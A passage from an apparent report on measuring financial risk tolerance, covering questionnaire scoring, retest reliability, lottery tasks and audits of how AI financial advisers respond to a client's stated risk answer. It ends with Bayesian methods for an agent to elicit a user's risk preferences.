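| How much would you put into a friend's gold mine? | Nothing (1) | Six months' salary (4) |

The points add up to a total between 13 and 47. A score of 18 or less means low risk tolerance, 19 to 22 below average, 23 to 28 average, 29 to 32 above average, and 33 or more high.

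Some of the questions, such as the game-show question, measure more than risk tolerance. The game-show question has four options, which score from 1 point for the cash to 4 points for the 5% chance of $100,000. The table shows the certainty equivalent of each option for two people with logarithmic utility who differ only in how much money they have.

| Option | Person with $10,000 | Person with $50,000 |
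|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in cash | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% chance of $5,000 | $2,247 | $2,440 |
| 25% chance of $10,000 | $1,892 | $2,332 |
| 5% chance of $100,000 | $1,274 | $2,823 |

The poorer person should choose the second option and score 2, and the richer person should choose the last and score 4. They have the same utility curve, so the difference comes from their risk capacity.

Answers to the gold mine question depend on beliefs as well as risk tolerance. The friend, an experienced geologist, estimates a 20% chance that the mine will pay back 50 to 100 times the investment. Someone who trusts that estimate should invest at least a little money unless they are extremely cautious. A person who answers "nothing" may simply doubt the geologist.

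Two other questions offer the same choice in different words. In one, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the other, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both, you end up with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cares only about the final amount should answer both questions the same way, for a total of 2 or 6 points.

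Many people instead take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss. Grable and Lytton knew of this tendency and deliberately included a question about losses. Someone who answers this way gets 4 points, halfway between the cautious and bold totals, so this pattern counts as moderate risk tolerance.

One response to these problems is to measure risk propensity, attitude, capacity and knowledge separately. *RIsk SCreening on the Financial Market (RISC-FM)* (Wahl and Kirchler, 2020) presents a questionnaire with a scale for each.

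### From a score to a portfolio

The Rutgers quiz gives a label such as "average" but doesn't recommend a portfolio. PreciseFP (2018), a product for financial advisers based on the same questions, converts the score to a scale from 0 to 100. It tells advisers to use the result to start a discussion, then choose a portfolio using their own judgment and the client's goals, circumstances and capacity for loss.

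An automated adviser needs a formula for this step, and suitability rules don't prescribe one. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, cite earlier research which found that robo-advisers turned short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways. The scoring of the 13 questions makes it easy to see how this can happen. Here are three formulas that a company could defend:

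- **Straight line.** The share in stocks rises evenly from 0% at a score of 13 to 100% at 47.
- **Bands.** The five labels correspond to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% in stocks.
- **Ranking.** A client who scores higher than 70% of other people gets 70% in stocks.

For the third formula, the table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 5.5. *The Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale* (Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) reports that average and standard deviation for 160,279 people who took the quiz online.

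| Score | Straight line | Bands | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 40% | 9% |
| 28 | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| 29 | 47% | 80% | 61% |
| 36 | 68% | 100% | 94% |

A client who scores 20 could have 9%, 21% or 40% in stocks, depending on the formula, although every formula gives bolder clients more stocks than cautious ones. The company that writes the formula therefore sets much of the risk, even when it questions each client carefully. The bands also create a jump of 20 percentage points between scores of 28 and 29, and a single answer can move a client from one score to the other.

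A travel agent that asked users to rate their risk tolerance from 0 to 10 would have the same gap. A rating of 6 doesn't show whether the user would pay $395 or $410 today to avoid a gamble on the fare. ESMA's preferred question, about the largest acceptable loss, is more useful here because the answer is an amount the agent can use directly.

### When the same person answers twice

A formula also passes on any error in the answers. Researchers can estimate that error by asking the same people the same question twice and calculating the retest reliability, which is the correlation between their first and second answers. Bakshi and colleagues did this with two public data sets.

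The Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of American households, asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take when they saved or invested. The four answers ranged from no risk to substantial risk for substantial returns. The question can refer to a couple's joint attitude, so the researchers kept only households where the same person answered both times.

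The other is the Basel–Berlin Risk Study, which asked people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 and asked some of them again six months later.

| | US households | Berlin | Basel and Berlin together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered twice | 3,712 | 109 | 171 |
| Time between answers | 2 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| Retest correlation | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Change in answer | 41% chose a different one of four levels | 34% moved by 2 points or more | 36% moved by 2 points or more |

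Most of the American changes were small, with only 7.5% of people moving by two levels or more. But a correlation of 0.47 between the two years is low for an answer that may determine how someone invests. If the answers followed a bell curve and you picked two people at random, the bolder person in 2007 would also be the bolder one in 2009 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of those people may really have changed their attitude to risk. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the American interviews, although the average answer barely moved. No crisis occurred during the Basel–Berlin retest, and its correlation was only a little higher. Even without a crisis, events such as losing a job or having a child could have changed people's attitudes.

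Two interviews can't separate a real change from a careless answer, but three evenly spaced ones can. Let ρ be the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's actual attitudes, and let s be the correlation between those attitudes from one interview to the next. If the errors are independent and attitudes change at a steady rate, then

correlation of neighbouring interviews = ρs

correlation of the first and third = ρs²

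ρ is the square of the correlation between neighbouring answers, divided by the correlation between the first and third answers. For example, if these correlations were 0.55 and 0.47, ρ would be 0.55² / 0.47, or about 0.64. Error would then account for 36% of the variation, and real change would explain the rest of the instability.

Bakshi and colleagues cite two earlier findings that suggest an answer. Kimball and colleagues estimated that error contributed more to people's answers about hypothetical gambles on their income than true risk tolerance did. Sahm found that lasting differences between people explained most of the systematic variation. These findings are compatible because people's underlying attitudes may be fairly stable even though any one answer measures them poorly.

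Asking more questions should reduce the error, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. Kuzniak and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 for the 13-question scale. This statistic measures how well the answers to a set of questions agree with one another, and for questions with similar variances it is approximately

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between two of them. An alpha of 0.77 from 13 questions implies an r of only about 0.2. Each question is a weak measure, and the total is much better than any of them.

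Even so, the total is imprecise. If 0.77 is the share of variation that reflects real differences, the typical error in a score is 5.5 × √(1 − 0.77), or about 2.6 points. A person whose average over many attempts was 28 would score 29 or more about 42% of the time, so the formula with bands would often switch their recommended share of stocks between 60% and 80%.

The actual error could be larger, because Cronbach's alpha is calculated from a single sitting. A bad mood that makes someone cautious on all 13 questions raises the agreement between their answers, but would show up as error in a retest a month later. Bakshi and colleagues found that AI advisers pass much of the noise in a single answer on to the portfolio.

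### Questionnaires, lotteries and real investments

A questionnaire can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so researchers compare it with other measures. In the original study of the 13-question scale, scores correlated at 0.54 with answers to the American survey's single question. Measurement error in both lowers that figure. Dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities corrects for this and gives 0.81 to 0.86, using the reliability estimates that Kuzniak and colleagues quote. The two questionnaires therefore measure nearly the same thing, but both rely on what people say about themselves.

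The score's link with people's investments is much weaker. Among the online respondents, its correlation with the reported share of savings in equities was 0.27, so it explained about 7% of the variation. Correcting for measurement error in the score raises this only to about 10%. The sample was unusual, because more than half were under 25 and 29% had no investments.

Bakshi and colleagues report that, among 2,859 households in the national survey, each step up in the four-level answer was associated with holding 10.4 percentage points more of their financial assets in stocks, after accounting for age, education, income and wealth. The difference between the most cautious answer and the boldest was about 31 points. In the 2022 survey, which used a scale from 0 to 10, each step was associated with a difference of only 0.9 points, or 9 points across the whole scale.

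But people's investments are a doubtful standard for judging a questionnaire, because many American employees kept whatever pension fund their employer had picked. For them, a low correlation between answers and portfolios could mean that the questionnaire measured their risk tolerance correctly and the portfolio doesn't reflect it. An agent that inferred a user's risk tolerance from their existing portfolio might likewise learn only the employer's default.

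Economists often prefer to watch people choose between lotteries for real money. The standard test comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants choose ten times between lottery A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize is the same in both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so B becomes steadily more attractive. The number of times a person chooses A measures their caution. The table shows six of the ten choices.

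| Chance of the larger prize | Average of A | Average of B | Risk-neutral person | Logarithmic utility of the prize alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A | A |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A | A |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B | A |
| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | B | A |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | B | B |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B | B |

The risk-neutral person chooses A four times, and the person with logarithmic utility chooses it eight times. But if the person with logarithmic utility counted the prize as part of savings of $1,000, they would also choose A only four times, because the prize would hardly change their total. The test therefore measures how people think about small sums as well as their attitude to risk.

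In Holt and Laury's experiment, most participants chose the safer option more often than a risk-neutral person would. Multiplying the prizes by 20 or more changed their choices little when the prizes were hypothetical, but made people much more cautious when the prizes were paid in cash. Asking a user to imagine losing $10,000 may therefore make them look bolder than they would be in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise conclude that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, and that different measurement methods give inconsistent results.

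People's stated attitudes to risk are also more consistent over time than their behaviour in lottery tasks, according to the reviews and large studies that Bakshi and colleagues cite. ESMA advises firms to avoid self-assessment of risk tolerance and to consider asking about specific choices under uncertainty. It has good reason to worry that clients will misjudge themselves, but a firm that replaced a self-rating with one lottery could end up with a noisier measure. Asking both kinds of question would at least show the firm where the answers disagree.

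### Whether people have one true risk tolerance

If two good methods disagree about the same person, one of them may be faulty, or there may be no single quantity for them to measure. Psychologists have reached different conclusions on this, partly from the same data. The Basel–Berlin study gave 1,507 adults a total of 39 measures of risk-taking, which fall into three groups:

- what people said about their willingness to take risks
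- what they chose in games and lotteries for money
- how often they reported doing risky things in daily life, such as smoking

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, looked for a general factor, a single tendency that would explain why people who score high on one measure also score high on others. Intelligence research uses the same method. Each measure x is divided into three parts:

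x = aR + bD + e

R is the person's general risk preference, D is a preference specific to one area such as money or health, and e is error. The loadings, a and b, are how strongly the measure reflects each preference. If two measures share only R, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. Two questions with loadings of 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.36, but a question with a loading of 0.6 and a lottery with a loading of 0.1 would have a correlation of 0.06.

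Frey and colleagues found a general factor among the self-reports that extended to the risky activities people reported. This factor was highly stable over six months, much like a personality trait. But self-reports correlated only weakly with behaviour in games and lotteries.

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six of the behavioural tasks in the same 1,507 people. Each person's apparent willingness to take risks varied between tasks, and so did the ranking of people from most cautious to boldest. Participants also seemed to use different strategies in different tasks. The researchers suggest that people may construct a risk preference when asked for it, in which case the method of asking helps determine the answer.

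Pedroni and colleagues found little agreement between tasks that measure risk tolerance, even after trying to account for problems such as low reliability. Unreliable tasks can correlate weakly even if people have a single risk tolerance. If two tasks each had a retest reliability of 0.3, their correlation could not be expected to exceed 0.3 even if they measured exactly the same attitude.

The general factor may, however, come mostly from how people describe themselves. People who like to think of themselves as daring may give daring answers to every question, including those about daily life. How researchers write questionnaires can also exaggerate the agreement between answers. Grable and Lytton discarded questions that didn't fit the others, so the agreement among their final 13 partly results from that selection and can't show that risk tolerance is a single trait.

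The evidence best supports a limited version of the first view. People seem to have a lasting general tendency toward caution or boldness, which many questions together can measure reasonably well. That tendency doesn't determine an exact certainty equivalent for a new decision, and some people may not have one until they think about it. Kortleve's finding that many pension savers would accept a wide range of risk levels is consistent with this.

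An agent can probably use a questionnaire to distinguish a very cautious user from a very bold one, but it is much less likely to distinguish the traveller who would pay $408 to avoid a gamble from one who would pay $395. It should treat a precise number from a short questionnaire as an estimate with a wide margin of error. It should also be careful about using an answer about pensions to decide how boldly to book flights, since risk preferences vary between areas of life.

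### How closely human advisers follow the client

Bakshi and colleagues cite evidence that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, even though advisers can use the same questionnaires and can also talk to the client and notice hesitation.

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study, used Canadian household records to compare how much of the variation in portfolio risk was explained by clients' own characteristics, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, and how much by which adviser they had. The adviser explained considerably more, and advisers' personal portfolios strongly predicted what their clients held.

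This could have happened because bold clients seek out bold advisers, but the adviser still mattered after the researchers accounted for lasting differences between clients, which in effect compares the same person's portfolio under different advisers. Clients could have changed in other ways around the time they switched advisers, but the result is hard to explain if advisers mainly carry out their clients' wishes.

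The advisers may have believed in what they recommended, since many invested their own money in much the same way. That doesn't help a cautious client whose adviser likes risk. The portfolios also cost about 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than target date funds.

These findings make human advice a poor benchmark for judging whether an AI agent takes the right amount of risk. They also show why consistent advice can be misleading. An adviser who puts every client 60% in stocks won't be swayed by a careless questionnaire answer, but will give a client who can't sleep after a 10% loss the same portfolio as one who would barely notice it.

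## Audits of how AI advisers use a stated risk tolerance

Human advisers often recommend the portfolio they prefer to clients who want something else. In *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professional and lay advisers how much various fictional investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups adjusted their advice to the client's characteristics broadly as portfolio theory recommends, but their own characteristics and portfolios also affected it.

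AI advisers seem to have the opposite problem. In a later comparison by the same team, which Bakshi and colleagues cite, a language model's advice responded to a client's declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the advice of either human group. The client's wishes should count, but one answer to a risk question is an imprecise measure of them and doesn't cover risk capacity at all.

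### One answer among many facts

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured how much AI advice depends on the risk answer compared with everything else about the client. They tested GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 in five steps:

1. They created 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, investment horizon, risk tolerance and other details. They spread each characteristic over its whole range and kept the correlations low. Among real people, age and savings rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them an adviser used.
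2. Each model divided each client's money among 20 investment products, which the researchers grouped into seven classes, such as equities and cash.
3. For each class, they fitted a simple statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the advice from the client's characteristics.
4. They calculated each characteristic's share s of the surrogate's predictive weight.
5. They added up the squares of the shares, s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ². The total is 1 if the advice depends on a single characteristic and 1/k if it depends equally on all k of them.

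The index for GPT-4o's advice on equities was 0.78, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation in that advice. The index would be about the same if one characteristic had 88% of the weight and six others had 2% each. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight and income had very little. The largest GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly. Requiring GPT-4o to search the web lowered the index by 65% for cash but raised it by 16% for equities.

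Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse". They accept that nobody knows the correct portfolio for each client, but argue that no correct rule could depend almost entirely on one input. That claim is a little too strong. Suppose an adviser has equal numbers of cautious, moderate and bold clients, and normally puts 20%, 50% and 80% of their money in stocks. One client in ten in each group will need the money soon, and the adviser always limits those clients to 20%. This adviser fully respects risk capacity, yet stated tolerance explains about 78% of the variation in the advice. If three clients in ten needed the money soon, it would explain about 48%. Ross and Lo's clients covered a wide range of ages and horizons, so many of them should have had a reason for such a limit. A weight of 88% is therefore hard to defend, but 57% might be reasonable.

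*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) interprets similar results more favourably. Researchers at Bond University had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in equities for 1,000 fictional clients, five times each. Risk tolerance and time horizon had the most influence on all three models' choices, and the paper treats both as legitimate reasons for a recommendation. Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023), in *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, had found GPT-4's portfolios rather insensitive to time horizon. The difference may be due to newer models, since GPT-5.4 used more of the client's details than GPT-4o did.

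Each model gave 83% to 92% of the clients the same recommendation all five times, but all three models agreed on only 73% of clients. One example was a 45-year-old with a moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000. The estimated chance that this client would get the 90% portfolio was 4% with GPT 5.5, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. The researchers chose a borderline case, so most clients would see smaller differences. Still, clients who describe their risk tolerance as "moderate" leave much of the decision to the company whose model they use.

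### Two answers from the same household

Bakshi and colleagues tested how a change in a real person's answer to the risk question affects AI advice. They took 800 households from the American survey in which 41% of people changed their answer within two years. For each household, they wrote two profiles with the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. The profiles differed only in the person's risk answer, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. Seven models then recommended what percentage of each household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

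The table shows the average change in that recommendation, in percentage points. The first column includes people who gave the same answer both times.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
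| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

Randomness in the models explains little of this, because the same prompt produced nearly the same advice each time. Three rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest, changed the average movement in the advice by at most 2.5 points. The 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain it either, because the two sets of Basel–Berlin ratings moved the advice by 11 to 18 points.

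To see how the models turned answers into portfolios, the researchers described each of 100 other households 11 times, once with each rating from 0 to 10. On average, the recommended share of stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

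Advice was least stable for young people, moving an average of 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations also shifted more when they did. At a rating of 10, the models recommended about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 but 55% for those 60 and over, so an older client's advice had less room to move. Poorer households also received less stable advice, but age accounted for most of that gap. The audit excluded households with less than $5,000 in financial assets.

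These profiles were all tidy lists of facts. Real users word their requests very differently, as Choukhmane and colleagues showed, and many never state a risk tolerance. The advice they get may therefore vary for other reasons.

### How much the advice should move

Some movement is justified, because a changed answer may reflect a changed attitude. Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from the theory of psychological testing to estimate how much. Let x be a client's answer, t their true attitude and e the error in the answer, so that x = t + e. Let m be the answer that the client's other facts, such as age and wealth, would predict. The best estimate of the attitude is then

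m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

ρ is again the answer's reliability, meaning the share of the variation that reflects people's real attitudes, and R² is the share that the other facts predict.

In the American survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21. Of every 100 units of variance in the answers, 47 come from people's attitudes and 53 from error. The facts about a client predict 21 of the 47, so an adviser who knows them is left with 79 unexplained units, 26 from attitudes and 53 from error. The weight λ is therefore 26/79, or about 0.33. When a client's answer differs from what the facts would predict, on average only about a third of the difference reflects the client's attitude.

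The researchers' sample profile is a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000 and financial assets of $37,000. Number the four possible answers from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and suppose that this client's facts predict 1.8. The client chooses "average" risk the first time and "above average" the second time:

- First answer: 1.8 + 0.33 × (2 − 1.8) ≈ 1.87
- Second answer: 1.8 + 0.33 × (3 − 1.8) ≈ 2.20

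The estimate rises by a third of a level. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice changes by about 26.7 points per level, so taking both answers at face value would shift about $9,900 of the client's money into stocks, compared with about $3,300 with the correction.

To compare the models with this formula, the researchers needed to know how each model would respond to a client's true attitude. A model's ordinary advice might already discount the client's answer for error, in which case applying the formula would discount it twice. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a note saying that answers to the question were very reliable. Without the note, five models responded to the answer 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly. The formula would allow only 33%. By this standard, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3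 times as much as it should have.

That claim depends on five assumptions:

1. The answer is the client's attitude plus error that has nothing to do with the attitude.
2. The error also has nothing to do with the client's age, wealth and other facts.
3. The model's advice changes by the same amount for each step in the answer.
4. The correlation between the two answers measures their reliability.
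5. The advice a model gives after reading that the answer is very reliable shows its response to the client's true attitude.

The third assumption is only roughly true. In a later test, changing the answer by one level moved the advice by 33.5 points on average, but by 40.2 for clients who had previously answered that they would take no risk. The fifth assumption is impossible to check from outside, because a model could ignore the note or treat it as a request to follow the answer more closely.

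The fourth matters most. If some people's attitudes really changed between 2007 and 2009, the correlation understates how reliable each answer was at the time. The table shows how the result depends on reliability. The excess is how many times further the advice moved than the formula allows.

| Assumed reliability | Weight λ | Excess, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (the survey's two-year correlation) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
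| 0.57 (the six-month correlation) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 (average for self-reports in the six-month study) | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

An adviser should follow real changes in attitude, so the six-month figures are a fairer guide than the two-year one. Although they come from a different question and a small sample, they suggest that the models overreact by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4. This is smaller than the headline figure, but a substantial part of the movement would still be error.

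The formula also works poorly for people with unusual attitudes. Suppose a young, well-paid graduate's facts predict a risk tolerance of 2.5, but the graduate answers 1, refusing all financial risk. The corrected estimate is 2.5 + 0.33 × (1 − 2.5) ≈ 2.0, so the adviser would treat this client as someone who accepts average risk. That is the best guess across many such clients, but it is too high for those who meant their answer.

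### Three ways to steady the advice

Bakshi and colleagues tested three remedies that a company could add to its product. The first was a warning in the prompt that about 4 in 10 people choose a different answer a couple of years later. The warning reduced the average movement by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the warning also changed the level of risk. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. For the client with $37,000, that would be about $8,100 instead of $1,500. For clients who gave the two boldest answers, the recommended share of stocks fell by 6 to 8 points. The models moved everyone toward a middling portfolio, whereas the formula moves each client toward what their own facts predict. Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice became almost exactly as steady as the formula recommends,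 but the average share of stocks it recommended rose by 6 points, which a company checking only for steadiness would have missed.

The second remedy added the client's answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds. The researchers tested it on 171 people from the Basel–Berlin study. The advice moved 1.5 to 5.4 points less, but the differences between clients shrank by about as much, so most models became no better at telling clients apart. The average share of stocks also fell by 6 to 12 points.

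This doesn't rule out better questions, since these three asked about particular products and did not repeat the original question in other words. If a company asked three equally good questions about the same attitude and averaged the answers, standard theory puts the reliability at

3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 0.73

The weight λ that the adviser gives to the client's own answers would then rise from 0.33 to about 0.60, because averaging reduces error but leaves the differences in attitude.

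The third remedy was to ask the client about the change. Each of 200 households had an earlier answer on file and gave a new one. The adviser asked which statement described the client now and, if it differed from the earlier one, whether this was due to a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In scripted replies, some clients said they had misunderstood and that the old answer still held, and others said they had deliberately changed their minds. The table gives the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points, when the new answer was one level away from the old one.

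| What the adviser does | Client chose the new answer by mistake | Client really changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advises after a warning about error | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Asks the question, then advises | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| Gets the same question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The warning halved both the unwanted movement and the response to a real change, because it gave the models no way to tell the two clients apart. The question removed nearly all the unwanted movement and kept the response. Giving the models the same information in a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation.

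These results are a best case. The researchers wrote the question, so the test doesn't show whether an adviser would ask it on its own. Every scripted reply was clear and correct. The question offered "uncertainty" as a possible reason, but no scripted client gave it. Real clients may often be uncertain, and *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) treats users who are unsure of their needs as one of the main challenges for AI advisers. People may also defend a careless answer when questioned. If one in five mistaken clients insisted they had changed their minds, the average unwanted movement would be about 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 36.8 ≈ 8.9 points. New customers also have no earlier answer to compare with their current one.

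Even 8.9 points would be a large improvement on 33.5, and adding a question takes little effort. The audit's main tests and their checks cost about $98 in fees to the model providers, so a company could easily repeat them with its own returning customers' answers.

### Professionals and AI advising the same clients

Before 2026, the evidence suggested that the models took less risk than people do, even though they respond strongly to a stated risk tolerance. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared AI advice with that of 190 professionals at private banks in Western Europe. Each professional read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended one of seven portfolios for each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite did the same task with two prompts, one that included a human adviser's personal details and own investments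 and one that left them out.

The professionals' average recommendation was 3.68. Without the adviser's details, GPT-4o's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. When the prompt included them, Gemini was more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios if the adviser's own portfolio was risky, despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard any bias from that background. A company that describes its human staff in an agent's instructions could therefore pass the staff's taste for risk on to customers.

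King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarizes a later version of the study, which covered nine models. Most of the AI setups were still more cautious than the professionals, but some newer models recommended more risk. One setup with GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall distribution of the professionals' recommendations, though it may still have given individual clients different portfolios. Under the most cautious setup's advice, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 after 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove nearly all of this difference by reducing the human figure to about £190,300.

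Both versions conclude that AI caution costs clients money without making them much safer, but this depends heavily on the assumed returns. In the 2025 version's ten-year assumptions, each step up to a riskier portfolio adds about 1.07 percentage points to the expected yearly return and only 0.35 points to volatility. A common approximation values a portfolio at its average return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures the investor's caution and came to 5.2 for GPT-5.2's advice. At a volatility of 10%, an investor would need a γ of about 30 to refuse the next step up. On those assumptions, nearly every client should hold the riskiest portfolio, and the professionals were also far too cautious. The comparison shows that the AI advisers differed from the professionals, but gives little reason to think that the professionals were right.

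The professionals are a doubtful standard for other reasons too. Those whose own investments were risky tended to recommend the riskiest portfolios more often. The professionals also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did.

King's College London reports that most of the AI setups responded less than the professionals to differences between clients, while the models in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues responded strongly. The form of the information may explain the difference. In the bankers' study, advisers had to judge each client's willingness to take risk from a description of their wealth, income, experience and lifestyle, whereas in the audit the client had chosen a statement about risk. Models may rely heavily on a direct answer when they have one and make a safe middle choice when they don't. The two studies used mostly different models, so confirming this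 would require testing the same models with and without the direct answer.

### Whether an adviser should simply follow the client

One objection to these audits is that the client decides how much risk to accept, so an adviser should do what the client asks. Consistent with this, Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of strangers applies only when the person's attitude is unknown. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Bakshi and colleagues describe the move from 4% to 22% in stocks as overriding the client if the caution was real and as a correction if the answer was a mistake, but a single answer isn't enough to tell which it was.

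There is a good argument against adjusting a client's stated risk tolerance without telling them. Wealth, age and income may predict what similar people want, but a cautious graduate doesn't have to share other graduates' preferences. If a company does apply a correction, Bakshi and colleagues recommend a separate calculation that the company can check and explain to the client, because a warning in the prompt has side effects that are hard to predict.

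Respect for the client's wish is a weaker defence of what the models do now, because the wish is less specific than the advice. Someone who chooses "average" risk hasn't said whether to put 40% or 60% in stocks. The model chooses the number, and different models choose different ones. Even a 30-year-old who is "not willing to take any financial risks" may not realize that cash can lose value to inflation over 35 years. An adviser who explains this and asks again still respects the client's wish, and probably serves it better than one who immediately recommends no stocks.

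A client may be willing to take risks but unable to bear a loss. Suppose a client who calls herself aggressive has $20,000 for a house deposit that she must pay next year. If she held 80% of it in stocks, a 40% fall in the market would cost her $6,400, and she might no longer be able to buy the house. Under European suitability rules, an adviser could not rely on her answer alone.

The evidence on whether models respect such limits is mixed. The Bond University study found that time horizon strongly affected the advice, and Bakshi and colleagues found lower shares of stocks for older clients. But *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, which posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, found that they failed to account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. Giving a model pairs of clients who state the same high risk tolerance, only one of whom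 needs the money soon, would be a better test than measuring the weight it gives each input. A good adviser would recommend very different portfolios for the two.

These mistakes are more serious in a delegated agent than in an adviser, because a person can question an adviser's recommendation before acting on it. At the rates in the audit, an agent that adjusted a portfolio automatically would buy or sell stocks worth a quarter to a third of a client's savings whenever the client changed their answer. The agent should confirm the change with the client before it trades.

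## Ways for an agent to learn and check a user's risk tolerance

An agent can ask users about risk, observe what they do, or guess from facts such as age and income. All of this evidence is imperfect, so the agent needs a way to combine it and to decide when another question is worth the user's time.

### Asking directly

In the flight example, the agent could ask, "Would you rather pay $400 today, or wait for a 70% chance of $300 and a 30% chance of $600?" It then has to decide how much to trust the answer.

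Suppose half of all users are like the logarithmic traveller, who would rather buy, and half are like the risk-neutral one, who would rather wait. Users of both types misread the question or tap the wrong button 20% of the time. If a user answers "buy", Bayes' rule gives the chance that they are the cautious type:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the user answers "buy" again, the chance rises to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%. If the second answer is "wait", the two answers cancel out and the chance returns to 50%.

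The 94% figure holds only if the two mistakes are independent. If users repeat their first answer from memory half the time, two matching answers justify only about 86% confidence. Confidence also depends on the starting odds. If 80% of users were cautious, a bold user's first "wait" would make the agent only 50% confident that the user is bold, so bold users would have to give more answers before the agent believed them.

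A user's general statements about risk are usually more reliable evidence of their risk tolerance than their choices between hypothetical gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect direct instructions to work best for users who know what they want and can put it into words. They also warn that language models tend to apply instructions too widely, so a request for caution about one booking could make the agent cautious in unrelated decisions.

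### Choosing the next gamble

Real users don't come in two types. Suppose the highest price that a user would pay today to avoid the wait could be anywhere from $390 to $430. An adaptive method chooses each question in light of the previous answers:

1. The agent asks whether the user would pay $410, the middle of the range.
2. If the user says yes, it asks about $420. If not, it asks about $400.
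3. It keeps halving the range. After five answers, the range is $1.25 wide.

A fixed list of prices would need 31 questions for the same precision. But after one wrong answer, the search stays in the wrong half of the range. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is only a 33% chance that all five are right. A safer version gives every price a probability and updates all of them after each answer, so that later answers can outweigh a mistake. The last few questions also add little, because people find it hard to choose between options that are almost equally good.

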